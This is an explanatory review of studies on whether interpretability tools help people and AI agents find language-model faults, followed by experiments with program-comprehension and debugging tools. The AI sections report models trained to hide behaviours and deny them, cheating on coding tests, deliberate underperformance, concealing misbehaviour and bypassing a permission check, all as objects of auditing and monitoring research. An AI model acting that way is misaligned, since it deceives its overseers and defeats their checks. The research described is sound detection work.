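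Eidt and Feldhus used software to check the written explanations against the underlying data, and it confirmed 96% to 98% of the claims about attribution graphs and 87% to 92% of those about heatmaps. Some of these checks relied on the same AI model that had written the explanations. A student who correctly answers questions about an accurate description has understood the page, but hasn't shown that they can find faults.

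### ConceptViz and an unscored search

*ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for finding the features of a language model that match a chosen concept. A user types a word, and the tool suggests which layers to search and shows related features on a map. The user can then enter new text to see whether a feature activates, or strengthen and weaken the feature to see how the model's output changes.

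In one demonstration, an expert used a tool that compares how strongly a feature responds to each passage with how well the passage fits the feature's label. The expert searched for "plant" and found a feature labelled as referring to plants and related topics. One passage, which used "plant" to mean a factory, activated the feature strongly but fitted the label poorly. The feature was apparently responding partly to the word itself, which the label did not mention. This finding could help correct the label, but it did not show a fault in the model.

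The user study had 12 participants, all computer science students who already knew something about sparse autoencoders. After training, they had 20 minutes to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 to explore a concept of their choice. They then filled in a questionnaire and gave interviews. Their average ratings for the tool's parts, workflow and ease of use ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5.

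Li and colleagues' study shows that people who knew the subject liked the tool, but it does not report how many students found a suitable feature in the first task or how long it took them. The researchers could easily have scored that task and, for comparison, had half the students do it with Neuronpedia, an existing website for browsing features that supplied the tool's feature labels.

High ratings are weak evidence of anything beyond users' approval, as the confident data scientists and the placebo experiments showed. Most of these students said that exploring features was interesting, and after an hour of it they may have rated the tool highly for that reason.

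### SAEfarer and the classifier's mistakes

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool designed to help people find patterns in a model's errors. It therefore comes closest to addressing whether views of a model's internals help people find its faults. The researchers tried the tool on a language model that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. A sparse autoencoder split the model's activations into 6,144 features, of which eight could be active at each token.

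For each feature, the tool takes the articles that activate it and calculates

error rate = articles the model gets wrong ÷ all articles that activate the feature.

A user can sort the features by this number or by a particular kind of mistake. One feature, for instance, was associated with technology articles that the model had classified as business. The user can then read short extracts to see what the articles have in common.

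Sorting so many features will also produce some patterns by chance. Suppose the model gets 10% of articles wrong and each feature is active in ten articles. By chance alone, the model would get at least four of the ten wrong for about 1.3% of features, or roughly 80 of the 6,144. These features would appear near the top of the list. SAEfarer does show how often each feature is active, so a careful user can discount the rare ones.

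Five PhD students who worked on interpretability or explainability tried the tool in two-hour video calls. After a tutorial and some practice questions, they explored the news classifier for 30 minutes, with suggestions such as looking for features associated with mistakes. They rated the tool on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-item questionnaire, and gave it an average of 79 out of 100. The researchers did not plant a fault or score what the students found, and nobody worked without the tool.

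The interviews were more informative than the usability score. Some students found features with high error rates, but the extracts were too short to show whether the model had made a mistake or the article was mislabelled in the dataset. Several also doubted the quality of the features, partly because they could not reproduce a feature's behaviour with their own text. A tool with these problems can still get a high usability score, because the questionnaire measures whether a system is easy and pleasant to use, not whether it helps users find the right faults.

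A list of the misclassified articles would be a strong baseline for SAEfarer, because a developer could sort them by correct and predicted category and read them in full without looking at any activations. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that someone who already has the relevant data may learn as much about an image classifier by looking directly at how it handles that data as by using an interpretability tool. Kerrigan and colleagues have not yet shown that the features help people notice patterns they would miss in such a list.

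### The missing comparison

A limited search found no study that compared how well people find a language model's faults with and without sparse-autoencoder features. The ELIA study included attribution graphs but did not compare how well people find faults with and without them.

Evidence suggests that features contain information about a model's errors. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) tested GPT-2 small, a small and old language model, on 300 sentences in which it had to work out which of two people an action was directed at. It was right 79.7% of the time, and 146 of 24,576 features behaved significantly differently when it failed. Given a random failure and a random success, a simple classifier that used the 100 most informative features ranked them correctly 92.7% of the time. But a classifier that used the raw activations did about as well,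 at 92.9%.

A developer who only wants a warning that the model may be wrong therefore doesn't need the features, at least for this task. Any advantage would have to come from a person reading them to work out why the model fails, which this analysis did not test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a blinded exercise in detecting models that deliberately underperform, after which the researchers still disagreed about whether sparse autoencoders would have helped the investigating team. Controlled comparisons do exist for AI agents that look for hidden behaviour in other models.

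## Do AI investigators judge models better when they can read activations?

Human investigators are hard to use in controlled tests of auditing tools. Few people have the skills to search a model for what it is hiding, and once they know the answer, they can't search the same model again with a different tool. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools, starts each attempt with no memory of the last. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, give this as a reason to test auditing tools on agents. Experiments with agents can also be much larger, covering thousands of questions instead of relying on a dozen volunteers.

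### Predicting the effect of an edit

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published results from CHIVE, a system that finds odd behaviour in a language model and runs experiments to work out what triggers it. In the main test, CHIVE collected 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. An agent, Claude Opus 4.6, picked out behaviour that looked unexpected. It then tried about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt, collected 30 new responses each time, and compared how often the behaviour occurred.

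The randomNum error described earlier shows how such an experiment becomes a test question. When the agent renamed only the two parameters, the error appeared in 1 of 30 responses instead of 26, a drop of 83 percentage points. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error.

Each test question contains the claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard the cases in between. This gap allows for noise. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the measured change has a standard error of up to 13 points, so a change of 50 is very unlikely to be due to chance. The false claims are also plausible, because each describes an edit that the investigating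 agent chose to try.

A newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, then took the test. For each claim, it read the conversation and the proposed edit and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also make up to five calls to a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (which answers questions about activations) or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes activations in text).

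The score is the chance that the agent gives a higher probability to a random true claim than to a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The table shows the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B, including scores for two agents from other companies.

| Agent | Transcript alone | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
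|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript alone for any agent, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse.

The researchers had no obvious reason to want this result, since all four had worked on activation oracles and three on the natural-language autoencoder. They also tried hard to overturn it. They let Opus make 2, 5 or 10 calls, and varied how many token positions each call to the two autoencoders covered. They had another model, Claude Fable 5, improve the instructions and settings for each tool overnight. For short conversations, they gave Opus the natural-language autoencoder's text for every token at once. They repeated the test on a second model, Qwen3-8B, and on a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers.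 None of these changes produced a gain.

### Why the tools didn't help

The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly towards "this edit won't matter". Accuracy on false claims therefore rose from 74% to 81%, but accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, which implies that overall accuracy fell by about two points. Like the display in the invented example at the start, the tool made Opus more likely to give one answer without helping it distinguish true claims from false ones.

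The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but it almost never said that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues checked the natural-language autoencoder's output for 479 claims where the edit did matter. The text that Opus had requested explicitly stated the cause for only three of them (0.6%). Even the text for every token in the conversation stated the cause for only 1.2%, so poor choice of tokens doesn't explain the low rate.

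Weaker hints appeared for 47% of the true claims, but also for 30% of the false ones. Adding these hints to Opus's predictions from the transcript raised the score by only 0.001. Another language model judged what counted as a statement or a hint, so the percentages are rough.

Two cases show how the autoencoder's text could help or mislead Opus. In the first, Gemma had explained a fragment of computer code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The fragment was actually a by-product of decompiling, which automatically reconstructs source code from a finished program. Opus first thought that Gemma would drop its explanation if it saw the fragment without the surrounding decompiled code. But the autoencoder's text mentioned compiler optimisation at every token of the explanation and decompiling at none. From this, Opus correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the association and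 would repeat it even without the surrounding code.

In the other case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's text referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the text, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

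### Models with something to hide

Earlier tests of such tools had more favourable results, but they used models that researchers had trained to hide something. AuditBench is a collection of 56 such models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into some copies with documents that described it and into others with conversations that demonstrated it. They also trained each copy, in one of two ways, not to admit the behaviour.

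An agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. Five of the additional tools used the model's internals, and their value depended on how the model had been trained. Among the half of the models that were less resistant to admitting their behaviour, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for those trained on documents, but changed it by less than one point for those trained on conversations. Among the more resistant half, the tools lowered success by between three and four points.

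Two of the five tools alter activations instead of reading them, so these averages only partly answer the question about reading. Among the three that only read, activation oracles did best. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit in any group, but they did help in particular cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 of 16 with sparse-autoencoder features, and 14 of 16 with activation oracles. The sparse-autoencoder features helped by pointing the agent towards AI policy.

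Two tools that did not use the model's internals did slightly better still, with 15 of 16. They had a second model write many varied prompts, ran them all, and gave the agent the outputs. Tools of this kind also had the highest overall success rates, between 51.6% and 58.0%.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace planted biases that a medical model might plausibly acquire by accident. Their versions of Llama 3.1 8B tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, choose aggressive treatment for young patients, or choose low doses for Asian patients. An agent saw ten of a model's answers, could ask the model more questions, and then described the bias it suspected. Another model scored each description from 1 to 5. The analysis covered 163 models.

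Without any view of the internals, the agent found the racial bias most easily, and all three internal tools improved its score on that bias. The age bias was the hardest to find, and the tools did not help with it. One of them, which alters activations to push the model towards honesty, lowered the average score by 0.21.

The racial bias was probably easier to detect than the age bias because it appeared more often in the models' written reasoning. When a model with the racial bias chose a biased answer, its reasoning used the patient's race 79% of the time. Models with the age bias used the patient's age in only 9% of such cases. In this study, internal tools helped with the racial bias but not with the age bias, even though people often hope such tools will reveal what a model leaves out of its reasoning.

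### Ten decisions and a hidden rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues controlled what the models said about themselves. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to give the true reason for a decision, some a false one, and some no reason. An agent saw ten decisions, sometimes with a tool's output, and wrote down the rule it inferred. Another model then applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of predictions that matched the original model's decisions.

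| What the agent saw besides the ten decisions | Models that gave no reason | Models that gave true reasons | Models that gave false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons, if any | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Attribution graph | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models gave true reasons, asking them for their reasons worked best. Otherwise the best tool was relevance patching, which works backwards through the network to score how much each fact in the input contributed to the decision. The agent sees only these scores, much like a heatmap. Features and attribution graphs, which show the computation between the input and the decision, gave no reliable benefit.

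Even the advantage of relevance patching partly reflects how the agent handled the ten decisions. Zhong and colleagues also tested a simple program that had no access to the models' internals. It searched for rules of the right form that fitted the ten decisions, then combined those rules' votes. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns, and relevance patching scored 0.2 to 3.1 points higher. The program had a considerable advantage, however, because it was designed to search for the right kind of rule.

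Zhong and colleagues also analysed what each tool's scores reflected in the car-buying models. They first accounted for which fact was being scored and what value it had. Whether the fact mattered to the decision then explained a further 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but at most 2% of the variation in sparse-autoencoder scores. Sparse-autoencoder features apparently showed that the model represented the car's colour, for instance, but not whether the colour affected its decision. The natural-language autoencoder had a similar weakness in CHIVE, where its text mentioned the relevant part of the prompt without linking it to the behaviour.

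Planting a behaviour can also distort these tests in either direction. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted behaviour often shows up in the activations as a concept that isn't in the prompt, such as a secret word, so an agent can find it by looking for anything out of place. Natural errors are usually caused by something in the prompt itself, so nothing looks out of place.

But training can also damage a model in ways that hide the evidence. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the Pando models with a method that better preserved their general abilities. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into likely words, tended to become more useful on the models whose abilities recovered most. This is only a correlation, but some of the poor results in Pando may come from the models rather than the tools.

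### Evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool produces the right clue but the agent does not reach the right answer. One AuditBench model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Sparse-autoencoder features gave a strong hint by pointing to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and failed to find the cheating.

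Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents also neglected useful tools or followed the wrong leads. Agents never used one simple prompting tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Agents that read summaries of earlier test conversations asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. These examples do not involve activations, so the gap is partly a general weakness of the agents, and a better agent might get more from the same tools.

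The medical study includes a clear example of a false lead. A patient's record mentioned the drug valproic acid, but the model's reply mentioned lithium instead after the honesty tool altered its activations. The agent suspected a bias towards prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder and never tested the effect of the patient's age. The agent's average score for that model fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

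With another model, the agent saw words read from the activations, including the trigger ("Asians", "ethnicity") alongside its effect ("dosage", "smaller"). With this display, it correctly described the bias as underdosing, and its score rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

A common defence of these tools is that they suggest ideas for researchers to test, even if they can't settle which is right. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. The researchers described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. Both models had the right explanation among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

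The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and there were only four cases. The result also applies only to behaviour that somebody has already noticed. In AuditBench, the agent had to discover what the behaviour was, and the sparse autoencoder did sometimes help it work out where to look.

### How Anthropic uses the tools

Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on tests of new models. A typical finding is that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". In their summary of CHIVE, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the experiment may understate the tools' value for this work.

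The most basic difference is that anyone can answer CHIVE's questions by editing the prompt and running the model again, while in practice researchers use the tools where no such check is available. Most of the behaviours in CHIVE were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in short stories, and a model may represent what it is doing more distinctly when it writes code to fool a grader. Researchers can also concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific, while CHIVE averages over all cases. And system cards often make claims about what a model believed, not about what it would have done with a different prompt.

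Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that the last point is weaker than it seems. If a tool indicates that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a permission check, this is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have respected the check. In CHIVE, the tools failed to help with such claims about what would have happened under different conditions. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

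Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, contrasts the tool's readable text with features and attribution graphs, which trained researchers have to interpret. Readable text is more convenient, but in CHIVE it was no more useful to Opus than a list of features.

Anthropic nevertheless relies on such tools more than before. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text as the basis for monitors on its production models, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

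One of Lindsey's reasons for the shift is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. As transcripts become less informative, tools that add nothing to today's transcripts could become more valuable. Another reason is the need to investigate incidents, which often requires finding out what in the context drove a model's decision. CHIVE tested almost exactly this, so its negative result is relevant to investigating incidents, even if they are more complicated than a misread function.

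### From agents to people

An agent can read hundreds of feature labels without tiring, so the amount of material is less likely to explain the result in CHIVE than it would be with human readers. If Opus could not work out from that output which edits mattered, a person given the same conversation and output would probably struggle too.

But a person might gain more from the tools than Opus does, because a person would probably learn less from the transcript. For the randomNum error, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". Opus can read the code and may suspect the parameter names without that description. Someone who hardly knows programming might learn from it what went wrong.

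Agents also differ too much to stand in for people. With access to the same autoencoder, Opus's score hardly changed, while Gemini's fell from 0.793 to 0.654. Gemini could have kept its original score by ignoring the autoencoder's text, so it evidently gave the text too much weight. People might do the same with fluent descriptions of a model's "thoughts", or they might be more sceptical than either agent. The experiments can't show how the tools would affect people's trust, or whether people would get better at using them with practice.

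## Do programmers understand software better when they can see what it did?

Programmers, like people who investigate a language model, need to find out why a system produced a wrong output. For decades, programmers have had tools that record and display what a program does while it runs. Researchers have tested several of these tools in controlled experiments.

### Source code and execution traces

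Source code contains the instructions for every input a program might receive. An execution trace records what the program did during one run, including which functions it called, in what order and with what values. Suppose a program can perform 64 kinds of check on a file, and one line of its code runs whichever check the user has switched on. A reader may have to search several other files to find out which check that line will run, whereas a trace shows the check's name with the call.

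Cornelissen, Zaidman and van Deursen explain in *A Controlled Experiment for Program Comprehension through Trace Visualization* that a trace shows precisely what a program did, but only during the recorded run. If a fault appears only when the input file is empty, a trace of a run on a non-empty file won't reveal it.

Most programmers use a debugger instead of a full trace. They set a breakpoint, a line where the program will pause, and look at the values of its variables when it does. Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel (2026), in *Tracers for debugging and program exploration*, object that this provides only isolated snapshots, so programmers have to work out for themselves how the values changed in between. Their own tool shows the complete trace in its main window. Programmers scroll through it alongside the source code and can point at an expression to see its value at that moment.

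Complete traces are hard to use because they are so large. Cornelissen and colleagues cite an experiment by Steven Reiss and Manos Renieris that produced a gigabyte of data for every two seconds of running C or C++ code, or every ten seconds of Java. In *Encoding program executions*, Reiss and Renieris concluded that raw traces are usually too large and unstructured for people to use directly, and proposed selecting part of the data and compressing it before displaying it.

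### Eclipse with and without a trace viewer

Cornelissen and colleagues found 21 trace visualisation techniques published between 1988 and 2008. Nearly all the evaluations were case studies, and none measured in a controlled experiment whether the display helped people understand a program. They therefore ran such an experiment on their own tool, Extravis.

Extravis displays a trace in two linked views. One arranges the program's classes, which are its main units of code, around a circle and draws lines between those that called each other. The other lists the calls in chronological order, so different phases of the run form visible patterns.

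The 34 participants were 14 PhD candidates, nine master's students, three postdocs, two professors and six people from industry. They had to understand Checkstyle, a 57,000-line program that checks Java code against a set of style rules. Half of them worked in Eclipse, a standard editor with a built-in debugger. The other half had Eclipse, Extravis and two traces, of 31,260 and 17,126 calls. The researchers assigned people to the groups by hand to balance expertise.

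Everyone had 90 minutes for eight open questions, each worth up to four points. The table shows the average scores.

| Task | Eclipse | Eclipse and Extravis |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the main stages of a run | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Name three classes that many others call but that call almost none | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Find a class that might belong in a different package | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Describe the life cycle of one check | 2.5 | 2.9 |
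| List the calls between that check and a key class | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Find the extra calls for another check and explain them | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Explain how a warning reaches the user | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Work out whether a certain check reports warnings | 2.6 | 3.2 |

In the published results, people with Extravis took 22% less time than the Eclipse group (60 minutes instead of 77) and scored 43% more points (17.9 out of 24 instead of 12.5). Both figures cover only the first six tasks, because three people stopped before finishing the last two. Leaving out the last two favoured Extravis, since they included the one task on which its users clearly did worse. Explaining how a warning reaches the user took them about 16.5 minutes, compared with 11.9 for the Eclipse group, and they scored lower. Adding up the averages for all eight tasks gives Extravis a smaller advantage of about 32% more points and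 11% less time.

Most of the gain came from three tasks, which account for 4.6 of the 5.4 extra points on the first six. All three asked which parts of the program call which others, and Extravis displays those calls. People with only Eclipse had to open many files, and some calls were hard to find because a class had inherited them from another class. The benefit was much smaller for tasks that asked for a general description. When describing the life cycle of a check, people in both groups often missed that the program destroys the check at the end, which is hard to see in either tool.

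Cornelissen and colleagues suggest that Extravis users struggled with the warning task because they did not know what to look for in the trace. People with only Eclipse typically picked one check and followed its warning through the code. The researchers conclude that a trace is useful mainly to someone with a clear starting point, such as a class name, and can otherwise cause confusion.

The designers of Extravis also wrote the tasks, and two of them graded the answers. To limit bias, they based the tasks on a published list of things people typically do to understand software, and Checkstyle's lead developer reviewed the model answers. A more serious limitation is that the comparison group had no recorded trace, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from having a trace and how much from the way Extravis draws it. *GazePrinter* (2026), a study of a different tool for reading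 code, adds that 90 minutes with such a large program may have overwhelmed some participants.

The benefit of run-time information may also depend on the program. Cornelissen and colleagues describe a related experiment in which Jochen Quante gave some of his 25 student participants graphs built from run-time data. The students with graphs were faster and more accurate on one program, but the groups did not differ significantly on a second. The second program was a quarter of the size but came with three graphs instead of one, which may have been too much information.

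### The same trace drawn in different ways

Fittkau, Finke and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing Trace Visualizations for Program Comprehension through Controlled Experiments*, gave both groups a trace without the source code and varied the display. One group used Extravis and the other used ExplorViz, which draws the program as a city. Flat green boxes represent packages of code, purple buildings represent classes, and orange lines represent calls, with wider lines for more frequent calls. ExplorViz hides the contents of a package until the user opens it, while Extravis starts with everything visible.

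The first experiment used PMD, a program similar to Checkstyle. Its trace had 279 classes and more than 421,000 calls. The second used Babsi, a small app for pharmacists written by undergraduates. Its trace had 42 classes and 388 calls. The analysis covers 24 students for PMD and 47 for Babsi.

| Average result | Extravis | ExplorViz | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMD: time | 47.7 min | 34.3 min | −28% |
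| PMD: score (of 18) | 8.4 | 13.6 | +61% |
| Babsi: time | 31.6 min | 29.1 min | −8% (not significant) |
| Babsi: score (of 22) | 9.4 | 13.0 | +39% |

Both groups had the same underlying data, so the trace alone can't explain the higher scores. Screen recordings showed where Extravis users went wrong. Some confused incoming calls, drawn in red, with outgoing calls, drawn in green. A call that happened only once appeared as a thin line that was easy to miss in a long trace. Users also examined the trace section by section but skipped some sections because nothing marked the ones they had already viewed. ExplorViz also had problems, such as overlapping lines and labels.

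The size of the advantage is less certain. Fittkau and colleagues developed ExplorViz and ran the experiments at their own university, although the students did not know this and the graders did not know which tool each student had used. ExplorViz users had an interactive tutorial, while Extravis users had an illustrated one because the Extravis source code was not available. Students in the PMD experiment also rated ExplorViz as faster and its tutorial as more helpful. The advantage was larger for the larger program, as one would expect if the main problem is the amount of material. But the two programs also differed in quality, and the students in the second experiment had less programming experience.

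Dashuber and Philippsen (2022), in *Trace visualization within the Software City metaphor*, made a closer comparison by testing two ways of showing activity on the same software city. The traditional version drew each request between components as a separate arc above the buildings. Their version, DynaCity, merged all requests between the same two components into one arc, which was brighter if the requests were more numerous or took longer. It also lit up the busiest buildings. Professional developers solved typical tasks 11.7% more correctly with DynaCity and saved 5.8% of the allotted time.

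These gains are much smaller than those of ExplorViz over Extravis, perhaps because the two displays were so alike. In a second experiment, all participants looked for the cause of a failure in a city whose arcs were coloured by error code. For one group, the buildings were coloured this way too. That group was 26% more accurate at identifying the faulty component and 33% more accurate at identifying the underlying cause. The building colours repeated information already in the trace, but evidently made it easier to find.

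Similar displays now exist for AI coding agents, whose records of messages and actions can also be very long. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested one with 20 people and ten recordings of real coding sessions. For each recording, participants answered a multiple-choice question about what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They were faster and more accurate with the new display than with the agent's ordinary log. The recordings show what the agent did, not its model's activations.

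### Starting from the output

Even with a good display, a programmer has to decide which part of a trace to look at, and programmers are not very good at this. Ko and Myers report in *Extracting and Answering Why and Why Not Questions about Java Program Output* (2010) that, in their earlier research, developers' first guesses about the cause of a problem were wrong almost 90% of the time. But people can usually see which part of the output is wrong, so Ko and Myers designed the Whyline, a debugging tool for Java programs, to let them start from that output.

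Their main example is a small paint program of about 500 lines. Three sliders set the amounts of red, green and blue in the brush, but the strokes come out in the wrong colour. Most developers who looked for this fault in Eclipse searched the code for the word "color", which appeared 62 times in nine files. With the Whyline, the search goes as follows:

1. The user runs the paint program and draws a stroke in the wrong colour while the Whyline records the run.
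2. After closing the program, the user moves a time slider to the moment when the stroke appeared.
3. The user clicks on the stroke and chooses a question from a menu, such as why the line's colour is black.
4. The Whyline displays a chain of events that led to the stroke and selects the last one, in which the program used a particular colour to paint it.
5. The user asks where that colour came from. The Whyline jumps back to the moment when the program created the colour and shows the code responsible.

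That code effectively sets the colour to (red slider, green slider, green slider), so the blue value comes from the green slider instead of the blue slider.

The Whyline goes back through the run by following two kinds of recorded link. A data dependency connects a value to the operation that produced it, as in step 5. A control dependency connects an event to the condition or function call that made it happen. For example, the stroke appeared because another part of the program had called the painting function. When a programmer asks why something did not happen, the Whyline finds code that would have produced the missing output and shows which condition prevented it from running.

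Nine people tried to find the slider fault with the Whyline after one or two minutes of training. Their median time was 4 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for 18 experienced developers who had used Eclipse in an earlier study. This difference is only suggestive, because the researchers did not assign people to the two tools at random. Most of the nine called themselves novices, and these novices tended to do better than the skilled developers who used the Whyline. The novices immediately asked why the line was black. The skilled developers first guessed at a cause and looked for a question that would test their guess, and they asked about the colour only when they could not find such a question.

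### Two real bugs in a large program

*Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) then reported a better test. The participants were 20 master's students in software engineering with a median of 1.5 years of industry experience. They had 30 minutes to investigate each of two real bugs in ArgoUML, a 150,000-line program for designing software. Ten used the Whyline, and the other ten used a debugger with breakpoints, built into the same interface so that the layout would not favor either group.

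The first task was to find out how to remove a checkbox that did nothing. All ten Whyline users succeeded, compared with three of the ten debugger users, and the Whyline users took about half as long. The well-known result that the Whyline made people about three times as successful and twice as fast comes from this task.

The second bug was harder. A drop-down list was supposed to contain every class in a project, but it left out any class that had the same name as another. Four Whyline users found the cause, and no debugger users did. Most people used up their time, so the groups did not differ in speed. Ko and Myers report the difference in success as statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives *p* = 0.003 for the first bug and *p* = 0.09 for the second, so the evidence is good for the first bug but weaker for the second.

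The Whyline also seems to have improved people's judgement of what they had found. Its users decided more quickly that they had found the faulty code, and they were generally right. Debugger users often read the code that contained the bug, decided it was unimportant and never came back to it.

But people who found the right code did not always understand what was wrong with it. The checkbox was easy to remove once found, but those who found the cause of the list problem still took a long time to understand it. As Ko and Myers explain, the Whyline can show what caused an output but has no information about what the program was supposed to do. Somebody still has to recognise that a list of classes should allow two with the same name.

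The experiment had other limits. The students did not know ArgoUML beforehand, and neither group could edit the program, which programmers often do to test an idea. Recording also made interactive programs two to eight times slower, and Ko and Myers considered it impractical to record more than a few minutes. The questions in the menu use names from the source code, so badly chosen names make the questions hard to understand.

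### Later tools that answer "why"

A limited search found no direct replication of the Whyline experiment, but researchers have adapted the idea to other settings. *NuzzleBug* (Deiner and Fraser, 2023) adapts it to Scratch, a language in which children build programs out of coloured blocks. In one example, a fish should collect stars, but nothing happens when it touches one. A child can ask why the star's position didn't change. The answer shows that the program checked only once, at the start, whether the fish was touching the star. The check should have been inside a loop.

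Deiner and Fraser found that pupils who had learned about debugging could fix faults with this tool, often more effectively than without it. But pupils needed dedicated training, and even a correct answer from the tool did not always help them understand the fault or how to fix it. Ko and Myers had seen the same problem with much more experienced programmers.

*WhyFlow* (2025) applies the idea to taint analysis, which checks whether untrusted data, such as text typed by a stranger, could reach a sensitive part of a program. People who could ask "why", "why not" and "what if" gave 21% more correct answers and reported less mental effort. They asked about the results of the analysis rather than a recorded run, so the study supports letting people ask questions more than it supports showing them traces.

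Tools can also spare programmers from reading a whole trace by comparing several runs and showing only the differences. *Understanding Differences among Executions with Variational Traces* (2018) compared this approach with Eclipse's debugger in a small study. People using the debugger took longer than those shown the differences, averaging 27 minutes on one task.

Despite such results, debuggers that record a whole run saw limited use in industry until recently, when new commercial products appeared (Wang and LaToza, 2025, *How Omniscient Debuggers Impact Debugging Behavior*).

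### What people need besides a location

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) tested whether pointing programmers to the faulty line is enough to help them fix a bug. They first watched recordings of three programmers working live on the internet. One spent about 20 minutes trying out wrong explanations for an error message. He soon fixed the problem after two viewers suggested that the program was not linked properly to a library. He needed a better idea of the cause before he could search for the right information.

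In the main experiment, 20 developers each tried to fix three faults in web programs of 36 to 45 lines, writing down their hypotheses as they worked. At first they saw only the running program and a description of the problem, then the code and its documentation, and finally they could edit and run the code. When they first saw the code, they received either no help, two possible locations of the fault, or two possible causes with advice on how to test them. Each pair listed a wrong suggestion first, followed by the right one.

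| Help | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Two possible locations | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Two possible causes | 16 of 20 (80%) |

Developers without help had few hypotheses, and only three of their first 27 were correct, an error rate close to the one Ko and Myers reported. Across all three conditions, developers who had a correct hypothesis before they could run the code were much more likely to fix the fault. Seeing possible fault locations did not significantly help them form correct hypotheses or fix faults. One developer said that the suggested lines narrowed the search but did not show how to fix the code.

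In Alaboudi and LaToza's study, developers succeeded 80% of the time with suggested causes and 55% without help, which is about one and a half times as often. They write that suggested causes made developers six times more likely to succeed. That figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates, and comes from a statistical model that adjusts for experience and task. Their result that a correct early hypothesis made success five times more likely comes from the same kind of model.

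The experiment also gave suggested causes a considerable advantage. The researchers took the correct ones from published answers to the same programming problems, so half of the suggestions nearly gave away the solution. Knowing the faulty line also saves little searching in a 40-line program, so locations might be more useful in a program the size of ArgoUML.

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso tested the effect of showing programmers possible fault locations in somewhat larger programs. They used Tarantula, which ranks lines of code by how suspicious they are, based on which lines run in passing and failing tests. In the main experiment, 24 students had 30 minutes for each of two faults. One made square blocks in a version of Tetris rise when the player tried to rotate them. The other was in NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines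 for reading structured text files.

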